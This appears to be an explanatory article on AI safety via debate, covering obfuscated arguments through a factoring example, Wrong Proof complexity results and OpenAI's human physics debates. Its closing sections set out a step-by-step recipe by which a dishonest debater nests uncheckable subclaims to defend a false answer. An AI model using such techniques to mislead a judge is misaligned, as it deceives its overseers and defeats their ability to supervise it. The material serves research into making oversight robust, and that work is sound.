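# What it costs a dishonest AI debater to build arguments whose flaws an honest opponent cannot find

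## What is an obfuscated argument, and which costs are being compared?

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, ultimately a human, decides which one wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a training method in which two copies of a model debate each other repeatedly, and whatever one side gains the other loses. After training, a user can ask a question and take the answer without holding a debate, on the theory that the system has learned to give answers it could defend against an opponent.

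That theory depends on a comparison of costs, which Irving and colleagues state as their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the game with a software example. One system writes a large change to a codebase and the other reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input, and the author defends the value by tracing through the function. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, saying that a call to a software library does not behave as the author claims. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version. The judge can now settle this point about the code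 by looking up a version number, without reading the code itself.

Recursive debate follows a single path down a tree of claims. The main claim is at the top, and the subclaims below it together support it. Each subclaim has its own supporting subclaims, down to the leaves, which are statements the judge can settle directly. The judge checks only the leaf at the end of the path. That leaf can stand in for the whole tree only if the opponent steers well enough that they would have headed for a weak spot anywhere in the tree.

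### The PSPACE result and its assumption

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to ask which problems such a game could solve. Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve, and theorists use it as a rough stand-in for the problems that are feasible. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, whether or not anyone can find the proof quickly.

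The theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates the gap in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a method for finding such a list that is much faster than trying every group.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains P and NP, as well as problems that seem far harder, such as perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

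A judge who checks a single debater's proof can reach NP. An opponent takes the judge further. With one statement and one reply, the game settles questions of the form "is there a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge accepts?" Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every", so a long debate about a question q evaluates a formula like this, where H is the judge's verdict:

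∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, formulas of this kind can express every problem in PSPACE. This is the 2018 theorem that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gives the right answer.

Optimal play is a demanding assumption, as another example from the same paper shows. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers have at most 200 binary digits. The first debater gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one half-count is false too. The opponent names a false half-count, the first debater splits that half in the same way, and after about 200 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge does some addition and subtraction, then tests that number for primality.

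To know which half to name, the opponent needed the true counts. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n-digit binary numbers, or about 10³⁰ steps for 200 digits. The judge's work is trivial because the debaters do all the hard work, and the theorem does not measure how much computation that takes.

The paper's complexity model allows the debaters "arbitrary computational power" because the aim was to find out whether human supervision would be the bottleneck if the models were strong enough. The paper describes its complexity results only as analogies. A later refinement, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), also defines both debaters as all-powerful. It proves that a judge who reads only a logarithmic number of bits of the debate can still decide everything that efficient debate can decide. For a computation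 of about a million logic gates, the bound is about 23 bits, which counts only what the judge reads.

The small 2018 experiment was not a demanding test of the assumption either. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels between them to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge's accuracy was 88.9% with these pixels, up from 59.4% with random ones. The programs had full access to the judge and simulated 10,000 continuations of the game before choosing each pixel. In a game of six moves, that much search greatly improves the chance of finding a refutation if one exists.

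### Knowing that there is a flaw without knowing where

Real debaters have limited computation. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that because of this, a dishonest debater in debates between people on physics questions could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called such arguments obfuscated. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the errors are. A small number of bad steps makes the argument invalid, and the argument is too large for naive search to find them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the most extreme version, in which exactly one subclaim is false and the opponent can do no better than guess at random which one it is.

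Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that theorists had worried for years that optimal play might be intractable in some cases. They added that people could often create such cases in ordinary language, and in a way that looked like honest argument.

This section distinguishes three costs, each measured in computation. Construction cost is the computation the dishonest debater uses to produce the argument. The second cost is the computation needed to know that the conclusion is false. Location cost is the computation needed to point to a specific false step. The last two can differ greatly. For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. People tend to confuse these two costs because, in everyday life, we usually learn that an argument is wrong by finding the mistake in it.

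The prime-counting debate fails in a different way from an obfuscated argument. With realistic computers, neither side would know the true count, so the debate could not reveal it. Barnes and Christiano wanted a mechanism that would let people learn anything the model knows. An obfuscated argument prevents this in cases where the model does know the answer, and so people should be able to learn it.

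An honest debater who can't find the flaw in a long argument gains little by telling the judge that there is probably one somewhere. The other side will say that the chance of an error is low enough to trust the conclusion. Checking individual steps is unlikely to settle the disagreement, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct, just as every step in an honest one is. A dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about a true argument, so the complaint by itself gives the judge very little information.

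Access to the dishonest debater's internal activations would not help either. Irving and colleagues suggested giving each debater access to the other's activations, which they expected to make intentional lies trivial to discover. That should expose a flaw the dishonest debater knows about, but the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw in an obfuscated argument is, so its activations would not reveal the location.

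### How the costs grow with the tree

If each claim breaks into q subclaims and the tree is d levels deep, the tree has q^d leaves. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses this number as the baseline for brute force, since a procedure that visits every leaf asks the judge q^d questions.

When q = 10 and d = 6, the tree has a million leaves. An opponent who knows where the flaw is needs six choices and one judgement. If only one leaf is false, an opponent who doesn't know where it is has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it in any one debate, and about a 37% chance of never reaching it in a million independent debates. The dishonest debater produces subclaims only for the nodes that the debate visits, which is 60 subclaims in all. Doubling the depth to 12 raises the number of subclaims to 120 and the number of leaves to a trillion.

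These figures may overstate how easy it is to lie. A blind search for the flaw takes q^d steps, but an intelligent opponent may do much better by noticing which branches look strained, so the actual number could be anywhere from a handful to q^d. The figures also assume very few flaws. If a quarter of the leaves had to be false for the conclusion to fail, a few random checks would usually expose the argument. And writing 60 subclaims takes little effort only if the dishonest debater can make each one plausible without knowing which are true.

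Finding the flaw is related to the P versus NP problem, because the judge can quickly confirm a false leaf once someone points to it, but finding it may be hard, as with Fortnow's 300 friends. If P equalled NP, and both the judge and the dishonest debater were known polynomial-time algorithms, a polynomial-time opponent could always find the flaw. Flaws can therefore be infeasible to find in this sense only if P ≠ NP, which remained unproved in early December 2026. Most theorists believe it, and Aaronson (2026) put his confidence at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. A proof that P ≠ NP would establish that hard cases exist, but not that a dishonest debater could produce them with little computation.

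Suppose a dishonest debater has T steps of computation to defend a false claim. Can it build arguments whose false step no opponent can find without using vastly more than T steps, say more than any polynomial in T? Or does whatever makes an argument hard to refute also make it hard to build, so that an honest debater with a comparable number of steps can always refute it? The 2018 claim effectively assumes the second answer. Li and colleagues explain that this can't be taken for granted, because identifying the flawed subproblems may be much harder than creating them. This is not a problem when both debaters can solve anything in PSPACE, but they call it a serious obstacle when the debaters are computationally bounded.

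### What the answer does to training

In training, the judge's verdict is the reward. Under the classic rules, a debater who cannot identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concludes that obfuscated arguments let a dishonest debater force a draw. Even a draw is a problem, because if false answers earn as much as true ones, the reward doesn't favour the truth and training will drift towards whatever is easier to produce. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think training is likely to settle on obfuscation in some settings, partly because it emerged without prompting in the debates that Barnes ran.

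One way to stop a dishonest debater from winning with obfuscated arguments is to have the judge reject any long argument once the opponent says it might hide a flaw. But the dishonest debater can then win by casting the same doubt on complicated arguments that are true. A debate protocol therefore needs both soundness, meaning that a dishonest debater cannot gain from a false claim, and completeness, meaning that an honest debater can win when its claim is true. It is easy to get either one by giving up the other. The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues deliberately gives up some completeness by rejecting certain true arguments whose conclusions depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of their subclaims, because it cannot distinguish them from false arguments built the same way.

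### What debaters in P can secure

Barnes and Christiano concluded, pessimistically, that if the debaters are limited to polynomial-time computation (P), the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. MA (Merlin–Arthur) is a randomized version of NP. It contains the problems for which a powerful but untrusted prover can write one polynomial-length proof that a polynomial-time checker, allowed to flip coins, will very probably judge correctly.

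The drop from PSPACE to MA limits debate to arguments that can be written out in full. The original hope was that the full argument could be an exponentially large tree, of which the debaters would visit only the parts that mattered. In the discussion under the post, a reader asked why each debater shouldn't write a complete argument at the start and then quote the weak passages of the other's. Barnes replied that this works only when the argument in the judge's terms is short enough to write down in full, which "gives us MA, not PSPACE".

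None of this proves that no protocol can do better. Barnes and Christiano said that they had no fix and could not see a way to distinguish obfuscated arguments from a certain class of honest ones. They insisted that the limit matters in practice, because an expert's reasons seldom take the form of a proof that a layperson could follow. An experienced physicist may be right to feel 90% sure of an answer based on concepts that took years to learn. Justifying that confidence in steps that someone without those concepts can check may require an argument that is too long to write, and too different from the physicist's own thinking for the physicist to spot an error in it.

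## How can a debater hide a flaw that it cannot find itself?

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with a question about factoring. A whole number greater than 1 is prime if only 1 and the number itself divide it, and composite if another whole number does too. Computers can quickly tell that a very large number is composite. Finding what divides it is much harder, and RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only if nobody can do so in a reasonable time. Their example was RSA-2048, a composite number with 2,048 binary digits that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge.

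The honest debater says that the number is composite, and the dishonest debater says that it is prime. To support this, the dishonest debater divides all the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of those claims is false, but neither debater knows which.

### A number small enough to check by hand

The debate is easier to follow with N = 8051, which is 83 × 97.

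The honest debater can prove that 8051 is composite without knowing these factors. Fermat's little theorem states that if N is an odd prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 8051 the remainder is 2274, which proves that 8051 is not prime but does not reveal the factors 83 and 97. The calculation takes only 12 squarings because each squaring doubles the exponent. The debater can replace each result with its remainder to keep the numbers small. Some composite numbers also leave a remainder of 1, so practical tests are more elaborate, but any other remainder proves that N is composite.

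The dishonest debater claims that 8051 is prime. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 8051 is just under 90, so the debater only needs to rule out the numbers from 2 to 89. It splits these 88 numbers into eight intervals of eleven and makes one claim about each: there is no factor from 2 to 12, none from 13 to 23, and so on up to 79 to 89. The first seven claims are true, but the last is false because 83 is a factor of 8051.

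Suppose the honest debater does not know the factors and challenges the interval from 35 to 45. The dishonest debater splits it into eleven smaller claims, one for each number. The honest debater challenges 41, the judge divides 8051 by 41 and gets a remainder of 15, and the dishonest debater's claim stands. The honest debater could have won by choosing the last interval and then 83, but the probability of doing that by random guessing is 1/8 × 1/11, or 1 in 88.

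A competent opponent would win this debate by trying all 88 numbers, or by noticing that 8051 is 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Even if N had 64 binary digits, an ordinary computer could try all of the roughly four billion candidates. The dishonest debater can hide the flaw only if N is much larger than that.

### The same debate with 2,048 binary digits

If N has 2,048 binary digits, its square root has 1,024, so there are about 10³⁰⁸ candidates. If the dishonest debater again cuts each challenged interval into eight, each round divides the number of remaining candidates by eight, and after 342 rounds only one is left for the judge to test.

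| | N = 8051 | N with 2,048 binary digits |
|---|---|---|
| Squarings to show that N is composite | 12 | 2,047 |
| Candidates up to the square root | 88 | about 10³⁰⁸ |
| Rounds of debate | 2 | 342 |
| Claims the dishonest debater writes | 19 | about 2,730 |
| Chance that blind challenges reach a factor | 1 in 88 | about 1 in 10³⁰⁸ |

In each round, the dishonest debater finds the new boundaries with a few additions and writes eight claims. An honest debater who guesses does even less, since it only names one of the eight. But to choose correctly by brute force in the first round, it would have to search intervals that each contain about 2 × 10³⁰⁷ numbers. Each additional round requires the dishonest debater to write eight more claims and makes an opponent who guesses eight times less likely to succeed.

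The honest debater can do better than guessing at random. If it knows that N is the product of two primes with 1,024 binary digits each, it can ignore small candidates, which improves its odds by a factor of less than four. It can also steer towards primes in the last few rounds, since the factors it is looking for are prime and only about one number in 700 of this size is. Together these tricks improve the odds by a factor of less than 3,000, which still leaves them worse than 1 in 10³⁰⁴.

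Better algorithms help much more. A post on Microsoft's developer blog describes one that looks for collisions among numbers generated from N. It estimates that the algorithm would need about 2⁵¹² of them for RSA-2048, instead of a search through 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates, but 2⁵¹² is still more than 10¹⁵⁴. Other known methods are faster still, and RSA's security depends on those being too slow too.

Barnes and Christiano's own version has only two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The dishonest debater chooses X so that the debaters think a factor is about equally likely on either side. This takes some judgement about where factors tend to be, but it is much easier than finding one. If the dishonest debater divided the range carelessly, the honest debater could gain an advantage by challenging the part most likely to contain a factor.

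### Why the dishonest debater can afford to be ignorant

The dishonest debater claims that each interval contains no factor. To write these claims, it only needs to know roughly how large N is. If N really were prime, it would write the same claims and they would all be true. Learning the factors would not help it write a better argument, because it would still have to deny that the interval containing them contains any.

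The honest debater needs to know much more. As Barnes and Christiano point out, if it could reliably tell which claim to challenge, it could factor RSA-2048. It could do so without an opponent, because the dishonest debater's replies are so mechanical that the honest debater could write them itself, choose the correct interval 342 times, and read off a factor at the end. Locating the flaw in this debate therefore takes essentially as much computation as factoring N.

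Fairly good intuition would not be enough either. An honest debater who chose the right interval 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would choose correctly in all 342 rounds in only about two of every 10¹⁶ debates. Under the classic rules, its 300 or so good choices don't count, because one wrong choice leads to a part of the tree where everything the dishonest debater claims is true.

### "One of these is wrong"

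The honest debater has a good reply. It can say that it doesn't know which interval claim is false, but at least one must be, because the primality test has shown that N is composite.

But the dishonest debater can say the same, as with other obfuscated arguments. In Barnes and Christiano's example, the honest debater's proof consists of a lemma and an argument that the lemma makes the primality test reliable. The dishonest debater can answer that it doesn't know which part is wrong, but that one of them must be, because its own argument shows that N has no factors. Checking individual steps seldom settles the debate, because nearly all the steps on both sides are correct.

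Barnes and Christiano note that a judge with enough computation to tell the two arguments apart in this way doesn't need a complicated debate. Both sides could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every line.

Even so, they did not think that this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look different. The honest debater could explain that checking a primality test is much easier than factoring. If the test's proof contained a mistake, a capable opponent would probably have found it, so the opponent's failure to name one is evidence that the proof is right. But nobody would expect an opponent to find the false interval, so failing to name it is not evidence that the claims are true. A judge could learn this and refuse to accept long lists of claims that intervals contain no factors.

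A commenter on the post asked why the judge couldn't verify all of the honest debater's steps. In this case the judge more or less could, because a textbook proof of Fermat's little theorem takes less than a page and a computer can repeat 2,047 squarings in a fraction of a second. The two replies look symmetric only to a judge who looks at individual steps and ignores what kind of argument they belong to.

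A complication in the honest proof, though, helps to explain how anyone can know that a flaw exists without being able to find it. Logicians use a system called PV₁ to study reasoning that involves only polynomial-time computation. Jalali and Ježil (2025), in *Feasibility of Primality in Bounded Arithmetic*, discuss what PV₁ can prove about the AKS algorithm, which in 2002 became the first primality test to run in polynomial time without randomness or unproved assumptions. If PV₁ could prove that every prime passes this test, it could also prove that every number above 1 that fails has a divisor other than 1 and itself. A standard theorem of logic would then turn that proof into a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the divisor. So if factoring is hard, PV₁ cannot prove that every prime passes. Jalali and Ježil proved the algorithm correct in a stronger system, which can also count the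 members of extremely large sets.

*Prime Factorization in Models of PV1* (2025) has a related result about a statement that sounds even more basic, namely that every number has a prime divisor. PV₁ cannot prove this if polynomial-time algorithms, including ones tailored to each input length, cannot factor a constant fraction of the products of two n-bit primes.

In a system like PV₁, a general proof that arguments of some type must contain an error also gives a quick way to find the error. So an honest debater who is sure there is an error but can't find it must have reasons other than such a proof. In the factoring debate, those reasons come from more powerful mathematics, which a judge can read in a textbook.

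### How unusual is factoring?

Irving has suggested that the example works because the gap between finding nothing and finding a prime factor is extremely wide. Weaker forms of obfuscation are common. If someone asks for the best design for a bridge, a debater may present the best one it has found while knowing that more work would produce a better one. In that case, an opponent with more computation can win, because extra work tends to produce a visibly better design. The judge can also give the extra computation to one side and then to the other, and see whether the answer changes.

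This doesn't work for factoring. An opponent that has ruled out a trillion candidate factors has nothing to show the judge, and doubling its budget barely helps. Irving suggests that a defence of debate would have to show that such wide gaps occur only in problems with extra structure that the honest debater can exploit.

Most numbers don't have this gap. About 88% of whole numbers have a prime factor below 100, so anyone can refute the claim that they are prime by trying the 25 primes in that range. RSA-2048 is different because somebody made it by multiplying two huge primes, which is easy to do but apparently infeasible to undo. In the factoring debate, this difficulty is already part of the question, so the dishonest debater doesn't have to create it. The debater could not use the same argument to defend the claim that a typical large number is prime.

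### Errors in proofs that nobody could write out

Factoring is an example of a total search problem, a general type of problem that theorists have studied for its own sake. The goal in a search problem is to find an object, such as a factor, rather than answer yes or no. The problem is total if every instance has a solution. TFNP is the class of total search problems whose solutions a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Finding a prime factor is in TFNP because every whole number above 1 has one and checking a proposed factor is quick.

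The pigeonhole principle gives another example. Suppose a program assigns a label to each of 2ⁿ inputs, and there are only 2ⁿ − 1 labels. Two inputs must share a label, and anyone given such a pair can check it by running the program on both inputs. The counting argument proves that a pair exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2018), in *Towards a unified complexity theory of total functions*, define a problem in TFNP called Wrong Proof. It starts from a consistent system of logical rules, meaning that correct use of the rules can never produce a contradiction. An instance is a circuit, a fixed arrangement of logic gates, that takes a number j and outputs line j of a supposed proof with 2ⁿ lines. Each line is short, containing only a formula and the numbers of any earlier lines it supposedly follows from, so a computer can check it quickly. Two of the lines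 contradict each other, so at least one line must be wrong. The task is to find a wrong line.

If n is 100, the proof has about 10³⁰ lines, but the circuit may have only a few thousand gates. The circuit resembles a dishonest debater in a recursive debate, who can answer a question about any node of the tree without writing out the tree.

Goldberg and Papadimitriou also show how to produce a false proof with little computation. Suppose we want to "prove" that no combination of true and false values for the n variables in a logical formula φ makes φ true. We can number the combinations from 1 to 2ⁿ. For each number i, the proof contains the claim that combination i fails to make φ true, followed by the claim that every combination up to i fails, which is derived from the first claim and the previous result. The last line is the claim that all the combinations fail.

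A small circuit can output any of these lines without searching for a combination that works. If φ has no solution, the proof is correct. If φ has a solution, the proof contains an error, and anyone who finds an error can quickly recover a solution from it. Many of the later lines are also false, but they follow correctly from the lines before them, so checking those steps doesn't reveal the error. Goldberg and Papadimitriou prove that building the circuit takes only polynomial time in the size of φ. If φ encodes the conditions that x and y are both greater than 1 and that x times y is N, the proof is essentially the dishonest debater's argument that N is prime.

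This recipe doesn't guarantee that there is an error to find, because φ may have no solution. Adding a second proof, also of exponential length, that φ does have a solution guarantees one. For the pigeonhole problem, this second proof shrinks the set of inputs one step at a time until two inputs are left with one label, where the shared label is obvious, and then works back up to the original set. The two proofs contradict each other, and all the errors are in the first. They look much more alike than a primality test and a list of intervals do, since both are far too long to read and a small circuit can output either one. A judge who already accepts the pigeonhole principle wouldn't need the long correct proof, but a judge with no such shortcut would have little basis for choosing between the two proofs.

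Goldberg and Papadimitriou show that a fast method for finding the error in such a proof would also solve every problem in several well-known parts of TFNP, including the search for pigeonhole collisions. They add that earlier work in logic shows that factoring reduces to Wrong Proof. So if factoring is hard, finding the error is hard in general.

This can happen even in resolution, a very simple proof system that derives new statements by combining two "or" statements that disagree about one variable. *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (2024) proves that finding an invalid step in a supposed resolution proof is at least as hard as every problem in PLS, the part of TFNP that covers searches for a local optimum. It does this by turning any instance of a standard PLS problem into a supposed proof whose invalid steps correspond exactly to the instance's solutions.

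The flaw is hard to find because the proof is described compactly. *Provable Reductions in TFNP* (Fleming, Grosser and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a proof is written out in full, finding an error takes only polynomial time in its length, whatever the proof system. A computer can check each line. Recursive debate deliberately gives up this safeguard so that nobody has to write out the whole tree.

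Wrong Proof shows that a debater can, with little computation, describe an argument that must contain an error without knowing where the error is, and that finding it can be as hard as some famous hard problems. This hardness rests on assumptions that, as far as anyone knows, are stronger than P ≠ NP. Goldberg and Papadimitriou recall an older result about TFNP, the class of search problems whose solutions always exist and are easy to check. No problem in TFNP can be among the hardest in NP unless NP equals coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short, checkable proof. Most theorists doubt that NP equals coNP, so a proof that P ≠ NP could leave open whether a fast algorithm finds every error of this guaranteed kind. But they also cite a result that if some problems in NP are hard on typical instances, then so are some problems in TFNP.

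The theorem also concerns the hardest instances of Wrong Proof, but a debater has to defend a particular answer to a particular question, and the theorem doesn't imply that a false claim about bridge design or software contains a hard search problem. It is about how hard it is to find an error, while a judge only has to decide which side to believe. A judge could easily recognise a proof that goes through every possibility without giving a reason for rejecting any of them, and could refuse to accept it unless the debater first showed that it could solve problems of that type. The danger to debate is greatest where dishonest arguments have the same hidden structure but look like ordinary expert reasoning. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that even mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

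## Can such an argument be built for any false claim?

Unlike the factoring question, most false claims don't contain a hard search problem. But Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They also gave a recipe that doesn't depend on the subject. If it works in general, a debater can hide a flaw in an argument for almost any false claim, possibly with little effort.

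### The physics debates

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how the experiments began at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Team members and paid contractors played the part of the AI debaters. Two debaters who understood a physics question argued for different answers in front of a judge who didn't, and one of them had to defend a wrong answer. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level will fall, rise or stay the same when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

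Judges hired online were often careless, so the team screened them. It accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but missed at least one easy physics question, which showed that the physics was still hard for them.

Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could dodge a question, pretend to misunderstand it, or change the subject. The team therefore switched to recursive debate, in which both debaters made a few short claims each round and objected to each other's. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

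Later rules deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing which point came next. Barnes explained the reasoning in an interview with Filan (2021). An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can steer the debate towards it and recover the lost points by winning. A dishonest debater steering through a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds a mistake. But an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument also keeps losing points without finding the mistake.

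### Questioning a saved copy

With the structure in place, dishonest debaters began to exploit ambiguity. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. When a step was attacked, the debater could use whichever meaning made that step true.

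The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent can later question a copy of the debater saved at the moment it made a statement. The copy doesn't know which step is in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer. If it says "only the ice", the opponent attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says "the ice and the air", the opponent attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If it answers differently each time, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so one version with human debaters used a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement.

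In theory this is a large gain. With all-powerful debaters, it expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that obfuscated arguments remain a problem.

Cross-examination forces a debater to settle on one version of its argument, which exposes the flaw only if the opponent can recognise it once every detail is fixed. In the factoring debate, every claim is already precise, and a copy of the dishonest debater knows no more than the original about which claim is false.

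Barnes and colleagues had already run into this in a debate about whether two pipes squirt water equally far, with Barnes playing both sides. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which says that a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. The principle assumes that no energy is lost, so the argument had to contain a mistake, but she couldn't find it. Building the argument took almost no effort because she was confused herself.

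A judge might well prefer the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler, but the team didn't want to depend on that. They expected that weighing two large arguments would stop working in subjects the judge doesn't understand, while checking one tiny claim might still work.

### What the argument trees looked like

For the 2020 write-up, Barnes and Christiano drew dishonest argument trees for three problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the questions below a node are supposed to imply the dishonest answer at that node. In one tree, answering "yes" to two subquestions is supposed to show that something speeds up. The argument fails if some node doesn't follow from the ones below it, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano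 saw no easy way to find the failure except by looking at every node, and at the early forks they couldn't tell which half contained it.

The honest trees were not much tidier. Two had around 30 nodes each when they were less than half filled in. Another, about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes when only one branch had reached a question that a judge could settle.

Barnes and Christiano also say that the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable. At the leaves, the largest disagreement was over a claim that the honest debater considered about 100% likely and the dishonest one 96% likely.

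The judge needs such high confidence because the scoring rule compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two debaters gave to the outcome. If the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%, the honest debater gains ln(0.999/0.96), or about 0.04, when the claim is true and loses ln(0.04/0.001), or about 3.69, when it is false. A judge with confidence p therefore favours the honest side only if 0.04p is greater than 3.69(1 − p), which means p must be above 98.9%. The 96% figure is reasonable for somebody who knows only that one leaf in 25 is false, and an honest debater would have to give the same figure for the leaves of a dishonest tree of that size.

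These examples don't establish how much effort it takes to build an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano don't report how often such trees fooled judges, how long the trees took to build, or how long a fresh expert would need to find the flaw. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried, Barnes answered "Not systematically". She told Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that the method works, and that they had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them".

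These trees were also small. A patient expert can read a few dozen nodes, so finding the flaws was tedious at worst. The claim that finding them becomes infeasible is an extrapolation to trees too large for anyone to read.

### The recipe

The debater starts with an answer that it has to defend, whether or not it is true. The steps are roughly these:

1. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
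2. Make sure the subclaim has enough substance to support the answer if the opponent lets it stand.
3. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would claim.
4. Assert the subclaim, and assert that it implies the answer. When the opponent challenges one of these assertions, treat that one as the new answer and start again.

If the answer is wrong, the two assertions in the last step can't both be true. Either the subclaim is false, or it is true and doesn't imply the answer. Neither debater can do better than chance at guessing which.

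If the opponent accepts the subclaim and challenges the implication ten times in a row, the dishonest debater can assume ten subclaims. If each subclaim independently has an even chance of being false, the chance that none is false is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Otherwise the debater has at least one false premise, and on average five, which makes a false conclusion much easier to defend. If the opponent instead challenges the subclaim in some rounds and the implication in others, it still has an even chance of picking the false assertion each time, so the chance that ten blind choices are all correct is also 1 in 1,024.

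The nesting is essential. If the debater listed the ten subclaims side by side, about five would be false, so an opponent who challenged one at random would pick a false one about half the time.

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic that works exactly. Let F be the false answer, and write A ⇒ F for "A implies F". The debater asserts A and A ⇒ F, where A is a statement with a 50% chance of being true. To defend A, it picks another such statement B and asserts B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. It defends A ⇒ F in the same way, using a statement C. Exactly one of the resulting four assertions is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The tenth level has 1,024 assertions, one of which is false.

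In the first step of the recipe, the debater asserts B ⇒ A instead of plain B to avoid adding a falsehood to a part of the argument that had none. B ⇒ A is certain to be true if A is true, and is true half the time if A is false.

### What good subclaims cost

In formal logic, suitable statements take no effort to find. Let A be the claim that some digit of pi, so far along that nobody has calculated it, is even. The debater asserts A, and also asserts that if A is true, then melting ice raises the water level. Logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first half is false. Since the claim about ice is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false, and nobody knows which. But no judge would accept the second assertion as physics, because a digit of pi has nothing to do with ice.

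The subclaim has to be relevant to the answer and impossible for the opponent to check, and these requirements conflict. Someone who understands floating ice knows that it displaces its own weight of water, that it melts into the same weight of water, and that the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing. These facts all bear directly on the answer (the water level stays the same), and that person wouldn't consider any of them close to 50% likely. To find a subclaim the opponent is unsure about, the dishonest debater has to move away from what the opponent understands, and the further it moves, the harder it is to keep the subclaim relevant.

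If the debaters are copies of the same model, a claim that one rates as equally likely to be true or false will get the same rating from the other. The dishonest debater can therefore easily find subclaims its opponent can't settle by checking which ones it can't settle itself. Most of the effort goes into trying subclaims until one is both undecided and relevant to the argument. That might take a few attempts in a subject where many questions are hard to settle, and be hopeless where few are.

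A dishonest debater can build such an argument with very little work when the claim is about a number that both sides can only estimate roughly. Barnes and colleagues imagine debaters who are counting the numbers in a huge range that have some property. They can count exactly only over short ranges, and otherwise they use an estimate that is right on average. Suppose both know that the true total for this range is a million, and the dishonest debater claims 1,000,016. It estimates the two halves at 500,300 and 499,620, which add up to 96 less than its claim, so it adds 48 to each and presents 500,348 and 499,668 as exact. On average each half is now 8 too high, but the honest debater's own estimates are far too rough to show which half is more wrong. Each further split takes the dishonest debater only two estimates and a little arithmetic, and the average excess falls to 4, then 2, then 1.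 Counts are whole numbers, so once the average excess is well below 1, the dishonest debater's counts are correct for most of the ranges that the debate could reach. By the time the range is short enough to check, an opponent who has been guessing which half to challenge will probably find nothing wrong.

Most subjects don't let a debater spread an error this evenly. This may be a general weakness of obfuscated arguments, according to a comment under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024). Such an argument has to spread the probability of error over many leaves, which "happens to be easy in the prime case" but may often be hard, in a way that people could recognise.

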